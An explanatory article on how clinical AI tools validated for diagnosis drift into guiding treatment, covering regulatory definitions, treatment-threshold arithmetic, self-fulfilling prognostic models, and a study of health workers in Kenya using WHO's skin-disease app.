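# When diagnostic AI comes to guide treatment: scope creep in clinical decision support

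## What is scope creep from diagnosis into management?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a health worker patient-specific information or advice for a clinical decision. Many AI tools of this kind only name a disease, or warn that one may be present, based on a photograph, a scan or a list of symptoms. Scope creep is the gradual widening of a tool's use beyond the task it was validated for. It runs from diagnosis into management when people start using a tool validated for recognising a disease to decide what to do about it.

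In a hypothetical case, a nurse at a rural clinic photographs a pale patch on a man's forearm, and an app on her phone returns "leprosy, high confidence". The nearest dermatologist is a day's travel away, so she asks in the app's chat box which drugs to use, and it gives her a list. The next morning she asks about the dose, because the man is thin and already takes something for his heart. Three weeks later the patch is red and sore, so she photographs it again and asks whether to stop the treatment. Each question follows naturally from the one before, and the diagnosis may well have been right. But the app's developers had only tested how often it named the correct disease across several thousand photographs, and had never checked its answers about drugs, doses or stopping treatment.

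The first photograph is part of diagnosis, the decision about which disease, if any, a patient has. Management is everything health workers decide afterwards: treatment, dosing, monitoring, follow-up, referral and the handling of complications. The developers used their photographs for validation, which means testing a tool for a stated task, with stated patients and users.

A tool also has an intended purpose (called "intended use" in US law), which is its maker's statement of the task, users, patients and setting it is for. *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, defines it as the "objective intent of the manufacturer", as reflected in the manufacturer's specifications, instructions and other published information. IMDRF took this definition from a 2011 Global Harmonization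 Task Force document. The intended purpose is a claim and validation is the evidence for it, but a maker can claim a purpose without validating the tool for it, or validate the tool for a purpose it does not claim.

Many clinical decision support tools deal with management from the start. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, notes in its guidance that people use the term "clinical decision support" broadly. It cites a 2014 government report that included alerts, clinical guidelines, condition-specific order sets, and diagnostic support. The National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment* treats diagnostic decision support as one subcategory, alongside support for treatment and prognosis. Recommending doses is therefore a normal use for an app, provided someone has tested its dose recommendations.

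Testers of diagnostic tools usually report sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the tool correctly flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for skin-related neglected tropical diseases (skin NTDs)*, for example, gives a sensitivity of about 80% for the World Health Organization's skin-disease app in a preliminary study of 605 patients in Kenya, so the app missed roughly one in five cases. Both measure how well the tool's answers match patients' true conditions, so a tool could score 100% on each and still contain no information about treatment.

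### What a tool's scope consists of

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), which supplements the 2014 document, lists seven elements that a good statement of intended purpose should cover: the medical purpose, the disease, the patients, the users, the environment, the contraindications, and the software's function, including its inputs, its outputs and where the outputs fit into the clinical workflow. These can usually be reduced to four: the task, the users, the patients and the setting.

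A tool can leave its scope when its users, patients or context of use change. A hospital might give nurses an app that its makers tested with dermatologists, or a clinic might use it on children when all the test photographs came from adults. IMDRF treats such changes as significant. It distinguishes between lay users, licensed professionals who are not physicians, general practitioners and specialists, and it counts two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different contexts of use.

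The nurse in the example could be within the app's scope for users, patients and setting but outside it for the task. The task is what matters here, though the four parts overlap. When she photographs the sore patch in week three, she is asking a new question, and she is also using the app on a kind of patient (someone three weeks into treatment) who may not have appeared in the test photographs.

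Diagnosis has a scope of its own, which Weissman, Zwaan and Bell (2024), in *Diagnostic scope*, define as the range of diagnoses found in a clinical setting. They divide it into the true scope (every disease that could be present there), the considered scope (those that clinicians and patients think of) and the observed scope (those that end up in the records, correctly or not). Each diagnostic tool also has a diagnostic scope, which may not match the clinic's. They give the example of pancreatitis. Gallstones and alcohol are the most common causes worldwide, but in some regions a parasitic worm causes nearly a quarter of cases. If developers train a tool on American records, its training data may include no such cases.

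This problem differs from scope creep, since a tool can miss a disease that isn't on its list while doing the job its makers built it for. But the two can occur together. If the nurse's app chooses from a list of diseases with no entry for a reaction to treatment, it will probably label her second photograph as one of those diseases.

### Three forms

In one form of scope creep, which might be called the reused output, the software's output stays the same but people use it to make a new decision. The nurse does this if she starts treatment based only on the app's output, which its makers intended as one suggestion to weigh against the patient's history and an examination.

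A similar real case comes from stroke care. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) sorts 104 AI products for reading medical images, all cleared by the FDA between January 2016 and October 2023, by their intended use. Triage products made up 59% of them. These products mainly output a flag or no flag, so that clinicians look at suspicious scans sooner. The FDA sent health care providers a letter about the triage products that look for a blockage in a large artery of the brain, reminding them that such software is not diagnostic and cannot rule a blockage out. The worry was presumably that a doctor who takes "no flag" to mean "no blockage" is using a triage product as a diagnostic test, and may withhold treatment because of the result. Strictly, this is scope creep from triage into diagnosis, which may then affect management. The letter does not show how many doctors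 had made this mistake.

In a second form of scope creep, the tool begins to return a new kind of output, such as a treatment plan. Sometimes this happens because the maker adds a function. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes two products close to this kind of change. It records a discussion held in February 2026 by the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, and is not a statement of the regulator's policy. TORTUS listens to consultations and writes them up as notes and letters, and it is unclear at what point it passes from documentation into decision support. Numan runs a health coach, currently sold as a wellness tool, and plans to have it explain customers' own blood results to them. Neither product started in diagnosis, but the movement is the same, from a modest function towards one with greater clinical importance.

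Both products run on large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and answer free-form questions. Such a product can move from diagnosis into management without the maker adding anything. As the MHRA report points out, the manufacturer's intent does not always determine what the model will output, especially without guardrails (technical limits on what it may answer). The nurse's chat box may have given her a dose simply because she asked for one.

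In the remaining form, retained care, the software stays the same but its users start to treat patients whom they used to refer. Before the nurse had the app, she would have sent the man with the pale patch to the dermatologist, who would have chosen the drugs. Quilter, Nyangacha and colleagues (2026) heard of such a shift when they interviewed users of a skin-disease app in Kenya for *Frontline Health Workers' Perspectives*. Retained care fits the definition of scope creep least well, because the app still names diseases, as its makers intended. But more now depends on its answers, because a mistake that a specialist could have caught may go unnoticed if the patient is not referred. Quilter and colleagues conclude that an app used this way may need to favour sensitivity over specificity, accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed cases.

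The phrase is older than the current argument about AI. *Evaluating the Implementation of a Remote-Monitoring Program for Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* (Van Lieshout, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes "technological scope creep" at a hospital in Ontario. Patients with this chronic lung disease measured their vital signs at home, and a respiratory therapist monitored the readings and telephoned them. Patients soon began calling her about prescriptions and any other health problem because they knew she would answer. A service for monitoring one disease had become a general care-coordination service, which nobody had planned or staffed. This creep was in the work around the tool and is closest to retained care, and the patients seem to have valued it. Scope creep means that people are relying on something untested, but it is not harmful by definition, because what they rely on sometimes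 works.

### Drift, planned extension and off-label use

Scope creep is easy to confuse with performance drift, which is a change in a tool's accuracy at its original task as patients, equipment or data change. Weissman and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic tool trained before a pandemic. The new disease was rare or absent in its training data, so the tool misses cases once the disease is common, even though its task has not changed.

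The remedies also differ. A hospital can detect drift by measuring sensitivity and specificity again on recent patients. The same measurement would not reveal scope creep in the nurse's app, which may still identify leprosy as accurately as it did at release even while she relies on it for doses. The terms are not always used consistently. The MHRA report lists performance drift and off-label use separately in one passage, but in another it describes "model drift" as changes in performance "beyond validated functionality", which sounds much more like creep.

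In a planned extension, the maker decides that its tool should do more, tests it on the new task and rewrites the intended purpose to match. IMDRF expects makers to reassess a product's risk category when such a change alters the stated use. A diagnostic app that gains a dosing function this way has a wider scope, but this isn't scope creep because the maker has tested the new function.

Off-label use, finally, means using a regulated product outside its intended purpose, which has legal consequences. It overlaps with scope creep, but off-label use depends on what the maker claims, while scope creep depends on what someone has tested. A doctor who treats a missing triage flag as an all-clear is doing both. A nurse who stops referring patients may be using her app exactly as its instructions describe, in which case her use is scope creep but not off-label. And if a maker adds "treatment advice"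 to the intended purpose without a study to support it, asking the product for a dose becomes on-label but remains untested.

### How regulators grade the role of software

In its 2014 document, IMDRF graded medical software by the role its output plays in care and the seriousness of the patient's condition. Software informs clinical management if it offers options or gathers information without triggering any immediate or near-term action. It drives clinical management if health workers use the output to guide the next test or treatment, for instance to aid diagnosis, aid treatment or triage patients. It treats or diagnoses if health workers will act on the output immediately or soon, either to give therapy or to establish that a disease is present. The role and the condition together place the software in one of four categories, with IV the highest in impact.

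| What the software does | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |
| Drives management | I | II | III |
| Informs management | I | I | II |

The grid is a shared vocabulary with no legal force of its own, but it is useful for showing what happens when people reuse an output. Software that analyses a skin lesion and determines whether it is malignant falls in Category IV. Software that photographs a lesion and tracks its growth, to supplement other information the clinician has, falls in Category III. Suppose the nurse's app is an aid to diagnosis and leprosy counts as a serious condition. The app is then in Category II. Once she treats on its answer alone, she is using it as a Category III product. Its official category stays the same because it is based on the maker's statement rather than on how the app is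 used in the clinic.

The grid is much less useful for spotting a move from diagnosis into management, because it groups treating with diagnosing in the top row and aids to treatment with aids to diagnosis in the middle row. IMDRF places a calculator that works out mealtime insulin doses for people with diabetes in Category II, two categories below the software that diagnoses the skin lesion. If the maker of the lesion software added a dosing function, the product would stay in Category IV, even though the evidence that it can diagnose a lesion would have no bearing on whether it can set a dose. The 2025 document comes closer to what is needed, because in it IMDRF lists diagnosis, treatment and monitoring as separate medical purposes and asks makers to specify which of these a product serves.

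## Why does accuracy at diagnosis not carry over to treatment?

Although doctors usually choose a treatment by the diagnosis, a study of diagnostic accuracy leaves out most of what that choice depends on: how harmful the treatment is, how much it would change the patient's outcome, what earlier treatment has already done to the patient, and which decisions come next. A more accurate tool makes the harm of treatment less of a concern, because fewer people receive the treatment by mistake. The other three problems would remain even if the tool never named the wrong disease.

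### How sure a clinician has to be

Clinicians often have to act before they are certain. In 1975 the physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treatment does more good than harm. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the derivation. The patient either has the disease or does not, and the clinician either treats or does not, so there are four possible results. Each has a utility, a number for how good that result is for the patient.

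| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician treats | U1 | U2 |
| Clinician does not treat | U3 | U4 |

The benefit of treating a sick person, B, is U1 − U3. The harm of treating a healthy person, H, is U4 − U2. If the probability of disease is p, treating gives an average utility of p·U1 + (1 − p)·U2, and not treating gives p·U3 + (1 − p)·U4. Treating is better when its average is higher, which is the case when

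p·B > (1 − p)·H, or, rearranged, p > H / (H + B).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. If leaving a sick person untreated is 19 times as bad as treating a healthy one, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If it is only one and a half times as bad, the threshold is 40%. In the examples given in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, which applies the threshold to rural Burkina Faso, extends the same reasoning to referring a patient to a higher level of care.

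Suppose a clinic uses a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients, of whom 5% have the disease. The tool flags 45 of the 50 sick patients and 95 of the 950 healthy ones. Of the 140 flagged patients, 45 have the disease, so a flagged patient has a 32% chance of having it.

Of the 140 patients the tool flags, 45 (32%) are sick, which is enough to justify a referral with a threshold of 5% but not a toxic drug with a threshold of 40%. Suppose that treating a healthy person does one unit of harm and treating a sick person brings 1.5 units of benefit. Giving the drug to every flagged patient would then bring 45 × 1.5 = 67.5 units of benefit to the sick patients and do 95 units of harm to the healthy ones. The clinic would do better to give nobody the drug based on the flag alone, even though the tool is correct for 90% of the patients it sees.

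Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on H or B, so measuring them more accurately would not reveal where the threshold lies. The share of patients with the disease also matters. If it were 20% instead of 5%, the same tool would produce 180 correct flags and 80 false ones, and a flagged patient would have a 69% chance of having the disease. For the toxic drug, treating flagged patients breaks even when about 7% of patients have the disease. A flag from the same tool could therefore justify treatment in a specialist clinic, where many patients have the disease, but not in a village clinic, where few do.

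In practice, nobody knows the threshold as exactly as the 40% in the example implies. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, there is no consensus on how best to determine it, and it varies with how ill the patient is and how much weight the clinician and the patient give to each risk. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that the original model's thresholds have typically looked implausibly far from the ones physicians act on. Still, on any sensible choice of numbers, giving a toxic drug requires more certainty than making a referral, and testing a tool for referral does not show that it provides that certainty.

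### High risk and large benefit

Even if the diagnosis is certain, the clinician still has to know what treatment would change. Suppose patient A has a 30% risk of dying, which treatment would reduce to 29%, and patient B has a 20% risk, which treatment would reduce to 10%. If a hospital can treat only one of them and chooses by risk, it will treat A. Yet treating 100 patients like B would prevent ten deaths, compared with one for 100 patients like A.

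A perfectly accurate risk model would give the 30% and the 20%, but not the 29% and the 10%. The second pair depends on what would happen under a different decision. Researchers have to learn that by comparing treated patients with similar untreated ones, ideally in a randomised trial. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) argues that predictive algorithms can show that someone needs to make a decision but cannot help them make it. A diagnostic tool provides less than a risk model, because it gives only the probability that the patient has the disease now.

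*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a large American project in the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But a simpler system, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

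In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals had usually put them straight into intensive care and the care worked well. Sending them home because of their low risk scores would have put them in much more danger. The project's researchers caught this before they used any model on patients. They assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and rejected them because there was no way to see what else the networks might have learned. They used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

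Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 of the project's patients and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and they suspected the same cause. These models were prognostic rather than diagnostic, and nobody was harmed, but the case shows why a larger dataset or a better algorithm would not have solved the problem. The models correctly predicted what happens to asthma patients under the care they normally get, but the hospital was about to change that care.

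A similar misreading of covid-19 data nearly influenced national policy. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of covid-19 deaths, built on the records of more than 17 million British adults, that gave current smokers a lower risk than non-smokers. One likely explanation is that the model also included respiratory disease. Smoking causes much of that disease, so the model attributed part of the harm of smoking to it. The researchers who built the model had warned against interpreting it causally, but policy-makers at first took it to mean that smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield people at high risk.

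### Predictions that come true because people act on them

When clinicians withhold treatment from patients with a poor outlook, a model's accuracy figures may not show the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's past growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing ones. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the people it was helping.

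Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 25 without. As long as everyone gets radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.60. Once the hospital follows the model, 15 more people die within six months and the AUC rises to 0.68, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. If the hospital monitored only the AUC, it would conclude that the model had improved.

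Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy, and they prove that it can happen even with an accurate model. If a treatment never makes any group worse off and a hospital gives it only to patients with a good predicted outcome, the AUC will stay the same or rise after deployment. The proof covers only the narrow case where the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. They support it with simulations but have no data from a hospital where this happened.

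Something similar does happen in intensive care. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses comatose patients whose doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support. The patients die, and if the prediction was wrong, their deaths hide the mistake. Retraining a model on such deaths can make matters worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustrative case in which a model predicts 9% survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Such patients therefore die without it, and once the model is retrained on their deaths, it predicts 0% survival.

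Effective treatment can also make a model look less accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the fall doesn't happen, and the model seems to have raised a false alarm. This complicates the usual check for performance drift, since a hospital that remeasures a risk model's accuracy may find that it has dropped because treatment improved or risen because treatment got worse.

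Good calibration, another measure of accuracy, doesn't show that a model helps patients either. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk go on to have the event. In the same narrow setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts acting on it has made no difference to anyone's outcome. Either clinicians treated patients as they had before, or they changed treatment only for patients on whom it had no effect.

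All of this concerns models that predict outcomes, where treatment decisions can make the prediction come true. A diagnosis is already right or wrong when the tool gives it, so later treatment can't make it true. The same danger arises, however, when clinicians read a diagnostic tool's confidence score as a sign of how badly the patient will do, or use the score to ration treatment.

To find out whether acting on a model helps patients, researchers have to compare patients' outcomes. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2022), in *From algorithms to action*, recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which groups of clinicians get the model. They also describe a cheaper option for treatments that have already been tested in a randomised trial. Researchers find the patients in that trial whose assigned treatment matched what the model would have recommended,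 and average their outcomes.

Another approach is to build a model that predicts the patient's outcome under each available treatment. Unless the data come from a randomised trial, the developers need a record of everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and hospital data rarely include all of it. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that cluster trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. These obstacles probably explain why developers so often stop at measuring accuracy, but accuracy is still not a substitute for evidence about treatment.

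### Patients who are already on treatment

Developers usually test a diagnostic tool on people who might have a disease, but a clinician who uses it during treatment applies it to people who almost certainly do. The tool's specificity hardly matters in a group of patients being treated for leprosy, because almost none of them are free of the disease. When the nurse from the earlier example photographs her patient again in week three and the app returns "leprosy", she learns nothing new. She wants to know whether the treatment is working or harming him.

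The app has had no opportunity to learn what a good response to treatment looks like. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist* (Ramanathan and Trayanova, 2026) explains that the labels in the training data define the task a model learns. If developers label every photograph with the name of a disease, the model learns to reproduce those names. To recognise a good response to treatment, it would need photographs of patients during treatment, labelled with how they were doing.

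Treatment also changes the signs that a tool uses. A steroid cream can fade a rash whose cause is still there. A patient whose blood pressure is normal only because of a drug can have the same reading as one who doesn't need the drug. A tool tested on untreated patients may therefore be wrong in either direction, and its published accuracy doesn't show how often.

Models that do include treated patients can mislead in another way, because doctors don't give treatments at random. Van Geloven and colleagues use the example of PREDICT, a set of equations for the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease, built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes blood-pressure medication, the equations give a risk of 11%. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. Past high blood pressure, which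 the equations leave out, probably explains the difference, because it both led doctors to prescribe the medication and raised patients' risk. But a doctor could take the lower figure to mean that the woman should stop her tablets.

Leaving untreated patients out of the data doesn't solve the problem either. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that developed models to predict how patients on ECMO would fare. All 58 included only patients who received ECMO, yet the stated primary aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Such data contain no information about how the patients would have done without ECMO.

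Ignoring treatment altogether can also make predictions misleading. British general practitioners use QRISK3, which estimates ten-year cardiovascular risk, to help decide who should take statins. Its developers ignored that some people in their data started statins during those ten years. A person may therefore get a low score because similar people began treatment later, so a low score doesn't mean they would be safe without it. This example alone doesn't establish how much QRISK3's scores are distorted in practice.

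### One reading against many decisions

Most diagnostic validation tests single readings, in which the AI gives one answer about one photograph or scan and that answer is compared with the true diagnosis. Managing a patient involves a series of decisions, each of which depends on the ones before it. The dose on day one affects the blood test on day seven, which affects the dose on day eight. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the treatment threshold also changes as the patient improves or gets worse.

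Errors can add up over a course of treatment. If a tool gave the right advice 90% of the time and treatment involved five decisions, all five would be right in only 59% of cases, assuming the errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be. A tool that has misjudged a patient once may do so again for the same reason, so errors would affect fewer patients, but more seriously. On the other hand, a clinician who sees the patient every week has several chances to notice and correct a mistake. Testing a tool on single answers can't show which effect is larger.

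Even tools built for sequences of decisions can handle them poorly. The AI Clinician, a proof-of-concept system from Imperial College London, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. It makes a recommendation every four hours, using 48 items from the patient's electronic record. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, see some advantages in this, since doctors get distracted and sometimes fail to adjust a treatment when the patient's condition changes. But the system ignores the patient's earlier states, so it could suggest a sudden change in vasopressor dose, against usual practice. It also has no data on unrecorded fluid loss, so it might recommend more fluid even when any clinician at the bedside could see that the patient is already waterlogged.

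When Habli and colleagues wrote, researchers had evaluated the system only on old records, without anyone following its advice. A weakness of this method is that researchers must estimate how patients would have fared under treatment they did not receive. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) had clinicians check such estimates for another treatment policy of this type against the full medical record. In one case, they did not find the predicted outcome credible. The patient had died of irreversible lung damage from advanced lung cancer and pneumonia, and he could have survived only with aggressive chemotherapy, along with careful support for his heart and circulation and a short course of antibiotics.

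### When the diagnosis does settle the treatment

One objection is that much of medicine rightly goes straight from diagnosis to treatment. If a scan shows a blood clot in a patient's deep veins or lungs, the doctor prescribes an anticoagulant. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a widespread consensus, based on randomised trials, that patients with such a clot should take anticoagulants for at least three and perhaps six months unless there is an obvious reason not to, such as bleeding. An accurate tool for finding clots would therefore seem to settle the treatment as well.

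For those first months, accuracy at diagnosis more or less does carry over to treatment. Trials have already shown that anticoagulants work, so the tool only has to find the patients to whom that evidence applies. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* similarly concedes that the distinction between predicting and estimating effects stops mattering for a decision when people can build the relevant expert knowledge into the algorithm. A good guideline is knowledge of that kind.

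The inference from diagnosis to treatment is sound if four conditions hold. Trials must have shown that the treatment helps nearly everyone with the diagnosis, so that nobody needs to work out who benefits. A positive result must raise the probability of disease above the threshold for that treatment in the clinic that uses the tool. The diagnosis must also cover the same kind of disease as it did in the trials. If the tool detects much smaller clots than doctors could see at the time of the trials, the patients it finds may have less to gain from treatment. Finally, somebody has to check for exceptions, such as patients who are bleeding, because a tool that analyses only the scan cannot.

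The diagnosis is also enough to justify treatment only for the first three to six months. After that, the risk of another clot is much lower, and whether to continue depends on how it compares with the risk of bleeding. Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a second threshold for this situation, in which the diagnosis is certain. Let M be the patient's risk of another clot without treatment, RRR the fraction of that risk which the drug removes, and Hrx the risk of serious harm from the drug. If a clot and a serious bleed are equally bad, treatment lowers the risk of harm by M × RRR and raises it by Hrx, so it is worthwhile when M > Hrx / RRR.

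Suppose a drug removes 80% of the risk of another clot and causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients. A patient should keep taking it if their risk of another clot without it is above 2.5%. For a patient who bleeds easily and has an 8% risk of serious bleeding on the drug, the threshold rises to 10%. Neither threshold depends on how clearly the original scan showed the clot.

A correct diagnosis helps answer only some of the nurse's three questions. Leprosy has a standard drug combination, so a correct diagnosis and a guideline could largely tell her which drugs to use, provided that the app's "high confidence" was high enough for her clinic's patients. The dose is an exception that somebody has to check, because the patient is thin and already takes a heart drug. Whether to stop treatment because the patch has turned red and sore depends on what the drugs have done to him in three weeks,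 and the app's accuracy at naming diseases has no bearing on that.

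## How does a diagnostic tool come to guide treatment?

The nurse with the leprosy app is fictional, but health workers in Kenya have used a similar app. They began keeping patients they used to refer, and then had to find out how to treat them. In this way, a tool that only identifies diseases can influence treatment without recommending a drug.

### The WHO skin app in Kenya

Neglected tropical diseases (NTDs) mainly affect poor communities. Nearly half of these diseases, including leprosy and scabies, show on the skin, but specialists who can recognise them are scarce. Most of Africa has fewer than one dermatologist per million people, compared with 36 per million in the US, according to the WHO Foundation's *Healing in Your Hand*.

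The World Health Organization (WHO) made its free Skin NTDs app for health workers without specialist training. The app has a reference guide in which users mark the affected part of the body, tick the signs and symptoms, and get a list of possible diseases, each with pages on diagnosis, management and follow-up. Users can also photograph the skin and send the picture to two AI image models, one for 12 neglected tropical diseases (NTDs) of the skin and one for 24 common skin conditions. The models return a short list of possible diagnoses, each with low, medium or high confidence. Only the reference guide gives treatment advice. WHO intends users to weigh the models' list against the patient's history and an examination, partly because the models may not cover the patient's disease.

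Tests of the models have measured whether they name the right disease. *The World Health Organization Skin Neglected Tropical Diseases App* (Pons, Romero-Lopez and colleagues) reports that in internal tests the NTD model put the right disease among its top five answers 99.8% of the time. Its first answer was right more than 75% of the time for most diseases. *OP44 Artificial Intelligence-Based Mobile Health Technology For Improved Access To Dermatological Care* (Carrion, Fuster-Casanovas and colleagues, 2025) judged the app against the consensus of three dermatologists. It reports the 80% figure from Kenya only for diseases with more training photographs, so the app may well do worse on the others.

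Quilter and colleagues studied what happened when health workers used the app in ordinary practice. They invited 50, chosen at random from clinics and hospitals in five counties where skin NTDs are endemic. Forty-seven came to a workshop in April 2024, where they learned to take usable photographs, interpret the list of diagnoses and ask patients for consent, and then used the app for about six months. In November, 36 returned for focus groups, and 15 of those also gave individual interviews. Most were nurses, clinicians or clinical officers (who do much of a doctor's work without a medical degree), and none was a dermatologist.

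Before they had the app, these health workers routinely referred skin patients elsewhere. Some saw as many as 150 patients a day, and one described the work with skin patients as clearing and referring. Patients had to pay for travel and wait for specialist clinics that might open only once a week or once a month, and some dropped out of care. Some health workers sent photographs to a dermatologist over WhatsApp instead, but didn't always get a reply. Referring patients also kept the health workers from learning, and they felt less able to treat skin conditions as they treated fewer of them.

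Participants said they managed more of these patients themselves with the app. One hospital clinician used to refer everyone with a skin condition to the dermatologist and now tried not to refer them all. Another had become the local expert on skin, and colleagues phoned on days off for help with the app. The patients whom participants kept mostly had common conditions. Participants were still more likely to refer a suspected NTD, especially when they could not confirm the app's answer from their own knowledge.

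A health worker who keeps a patient has to choose a treatment, and many participants found the app little help with that. One complained that it gave no information on treatment, although the reference guide contained some. Participants often used Google to look up treatments for the disease the app had named. They asked for treatment guidance to appear directly after the diagnosis, and Quilter and colleagues support the idea.

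The app's diagnosis had thus become a search term. If it was wrong, the health worker would read about the wrong disease, and even if it was right, the advice could come from an unreliable web page. Showing WHO's own guidance after the diagnosis would solve the problem of unreliable web pages, but not of wrong diagnoses. It might even make wrong diagnoses less likely to be caught, because a treatment plan directly below a diagnosis makes it easier to skip the examination that should come between them.

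Most participants said they compared the app's list with their own assessment and consulted a colleague if the two disagreed. When the app suggested yaws in an area where yaws is uncommon, one clinical officer grew suspicious and asked the patient more questions. A minority relied on the app much more heavily, including a public health officer who treated its answer as 100% certain. Quilter and colleagues worry that such users may be providing care beyond their competence.

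When a clinic treats patients itself instead of referring them, the health worker has to catch more of the app's mistakes. Suppose a clinic sees 100 skin patients and the app's first answer is wrong for 20 of them. If the clinic refers everyone, a dermatologist will see all 20, provided they make the journey. If it keeps 70 patients and the errors are spread evenly, 14 of the 20 will stay at the clinic. The real number would probably be lower, since health workers tend to keep the easier cases, but it would still be higher than under routine referral, even if the app's accuracy stayed the same.

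Participants also described substantial benefits. Patients got treatment sooner, spent less on travel and were less likely to drop out. They also had more privacy, because health workers who were unsure of a diagnosis used to call two or three colleagues into the room to look. Participants said they had learned a lot about skin disease. Only one had heard of the WHO training manual that the app's content comes from, so the app seems to have reached people the manual had not. For a patient whose alternative was a distant monthly clinic, treatment based on an imperfect diagnosis may have been an improvement.

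All of this comes from the users' own accounts. The study doesn't include referral counts, treatment records or patient outcomes. Some of the researchers had worked on the app, so participants may have been inclined to praise it, although independent facilitators helped to limit this. The changes may also fade as the novelty wears off, and the 11 users who did not return in November may have been the least enthusiastic. Carrion and colleagues also list fewer referrals among the app's benefits, but apparently based on the same interviews. The study is good evidence of how the shift from referral to treatment can happen, but it is weak evidence of how large the shift was and can't show whether patients did better.

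### One click from diagnosis to treatment

Some tools already offer what the Kenyan health workers asked for. *Structured prompting as reusable clinical tools* (Husum and Hügle, 2026) describes the Medical Council, a set of written instructions for a large language model (LLM). Anyone can try the tool on a website. A clinician pastes in a difficult case, and the LLM simulates a panel of three to six specialists who propose diagnoses and challenge each other's reasoning. The result is a ranked list of diagnoses. The clinician can then select some of them and press a button to get treatment plans. The tool also flags known complications of the leading diagnosis.

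Husum and Hügle developed the instructions on eight workshop cases and about 20 published case reports, revising them whenever the tool got a case wrong. The failures they describe are mostly diagnostic. An early version recognised each sign of a severe form of malnutrition but did not combine them into a diagnosis. A later version correctly identified a hormone disorder but missed the cancer that was causing it.

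Husum and Hügle compared several underlying models on a small set of cases and found that none reliably gave children's doses by weight. They concluded that their own instructions were at fault and revised them, but they have not formally evaluated the tool.

They openly call the tool a proof of concept and tell users to confirm every dose and contraindication in an authoritative reference. Nobody has validated the tool for diagnosis either, so the treatment button isn't strictly scope creep. But it shows how similar diagnosis and treatment advice may look on the screen. The same simulated specialists present both, so a clinician who has found the diagnoses useful has no obvious reason to trust the treatment plan less.

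### Tools that answer the next question

The Medical Council can offer treatment plans because an LLM will answer almost any clinical question. Husum and Hügle contrast the Medical Council with DETECTRA, an image model that looks for swollen joints in photographs of hands. DETECTRA cannot suggest a drug because its developers fixed its task when they trained it. A doctor who wants to treat the swelling has to consult another source, as the Kenyan health workers did when they opened Google. With an LLM, the doctor can ask the same tool about treatment, and the answer will probably be worded just as confidently.

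Clinicians ask general-purpose LLMs about both diagnosis and treatment. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, found that trainees used AI most often to suggest possible diagnoses in unclear cases. They also commonly asked about doses, alternative treatments and how drugs compare. Their usual tools were ChatGPT and the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference service.

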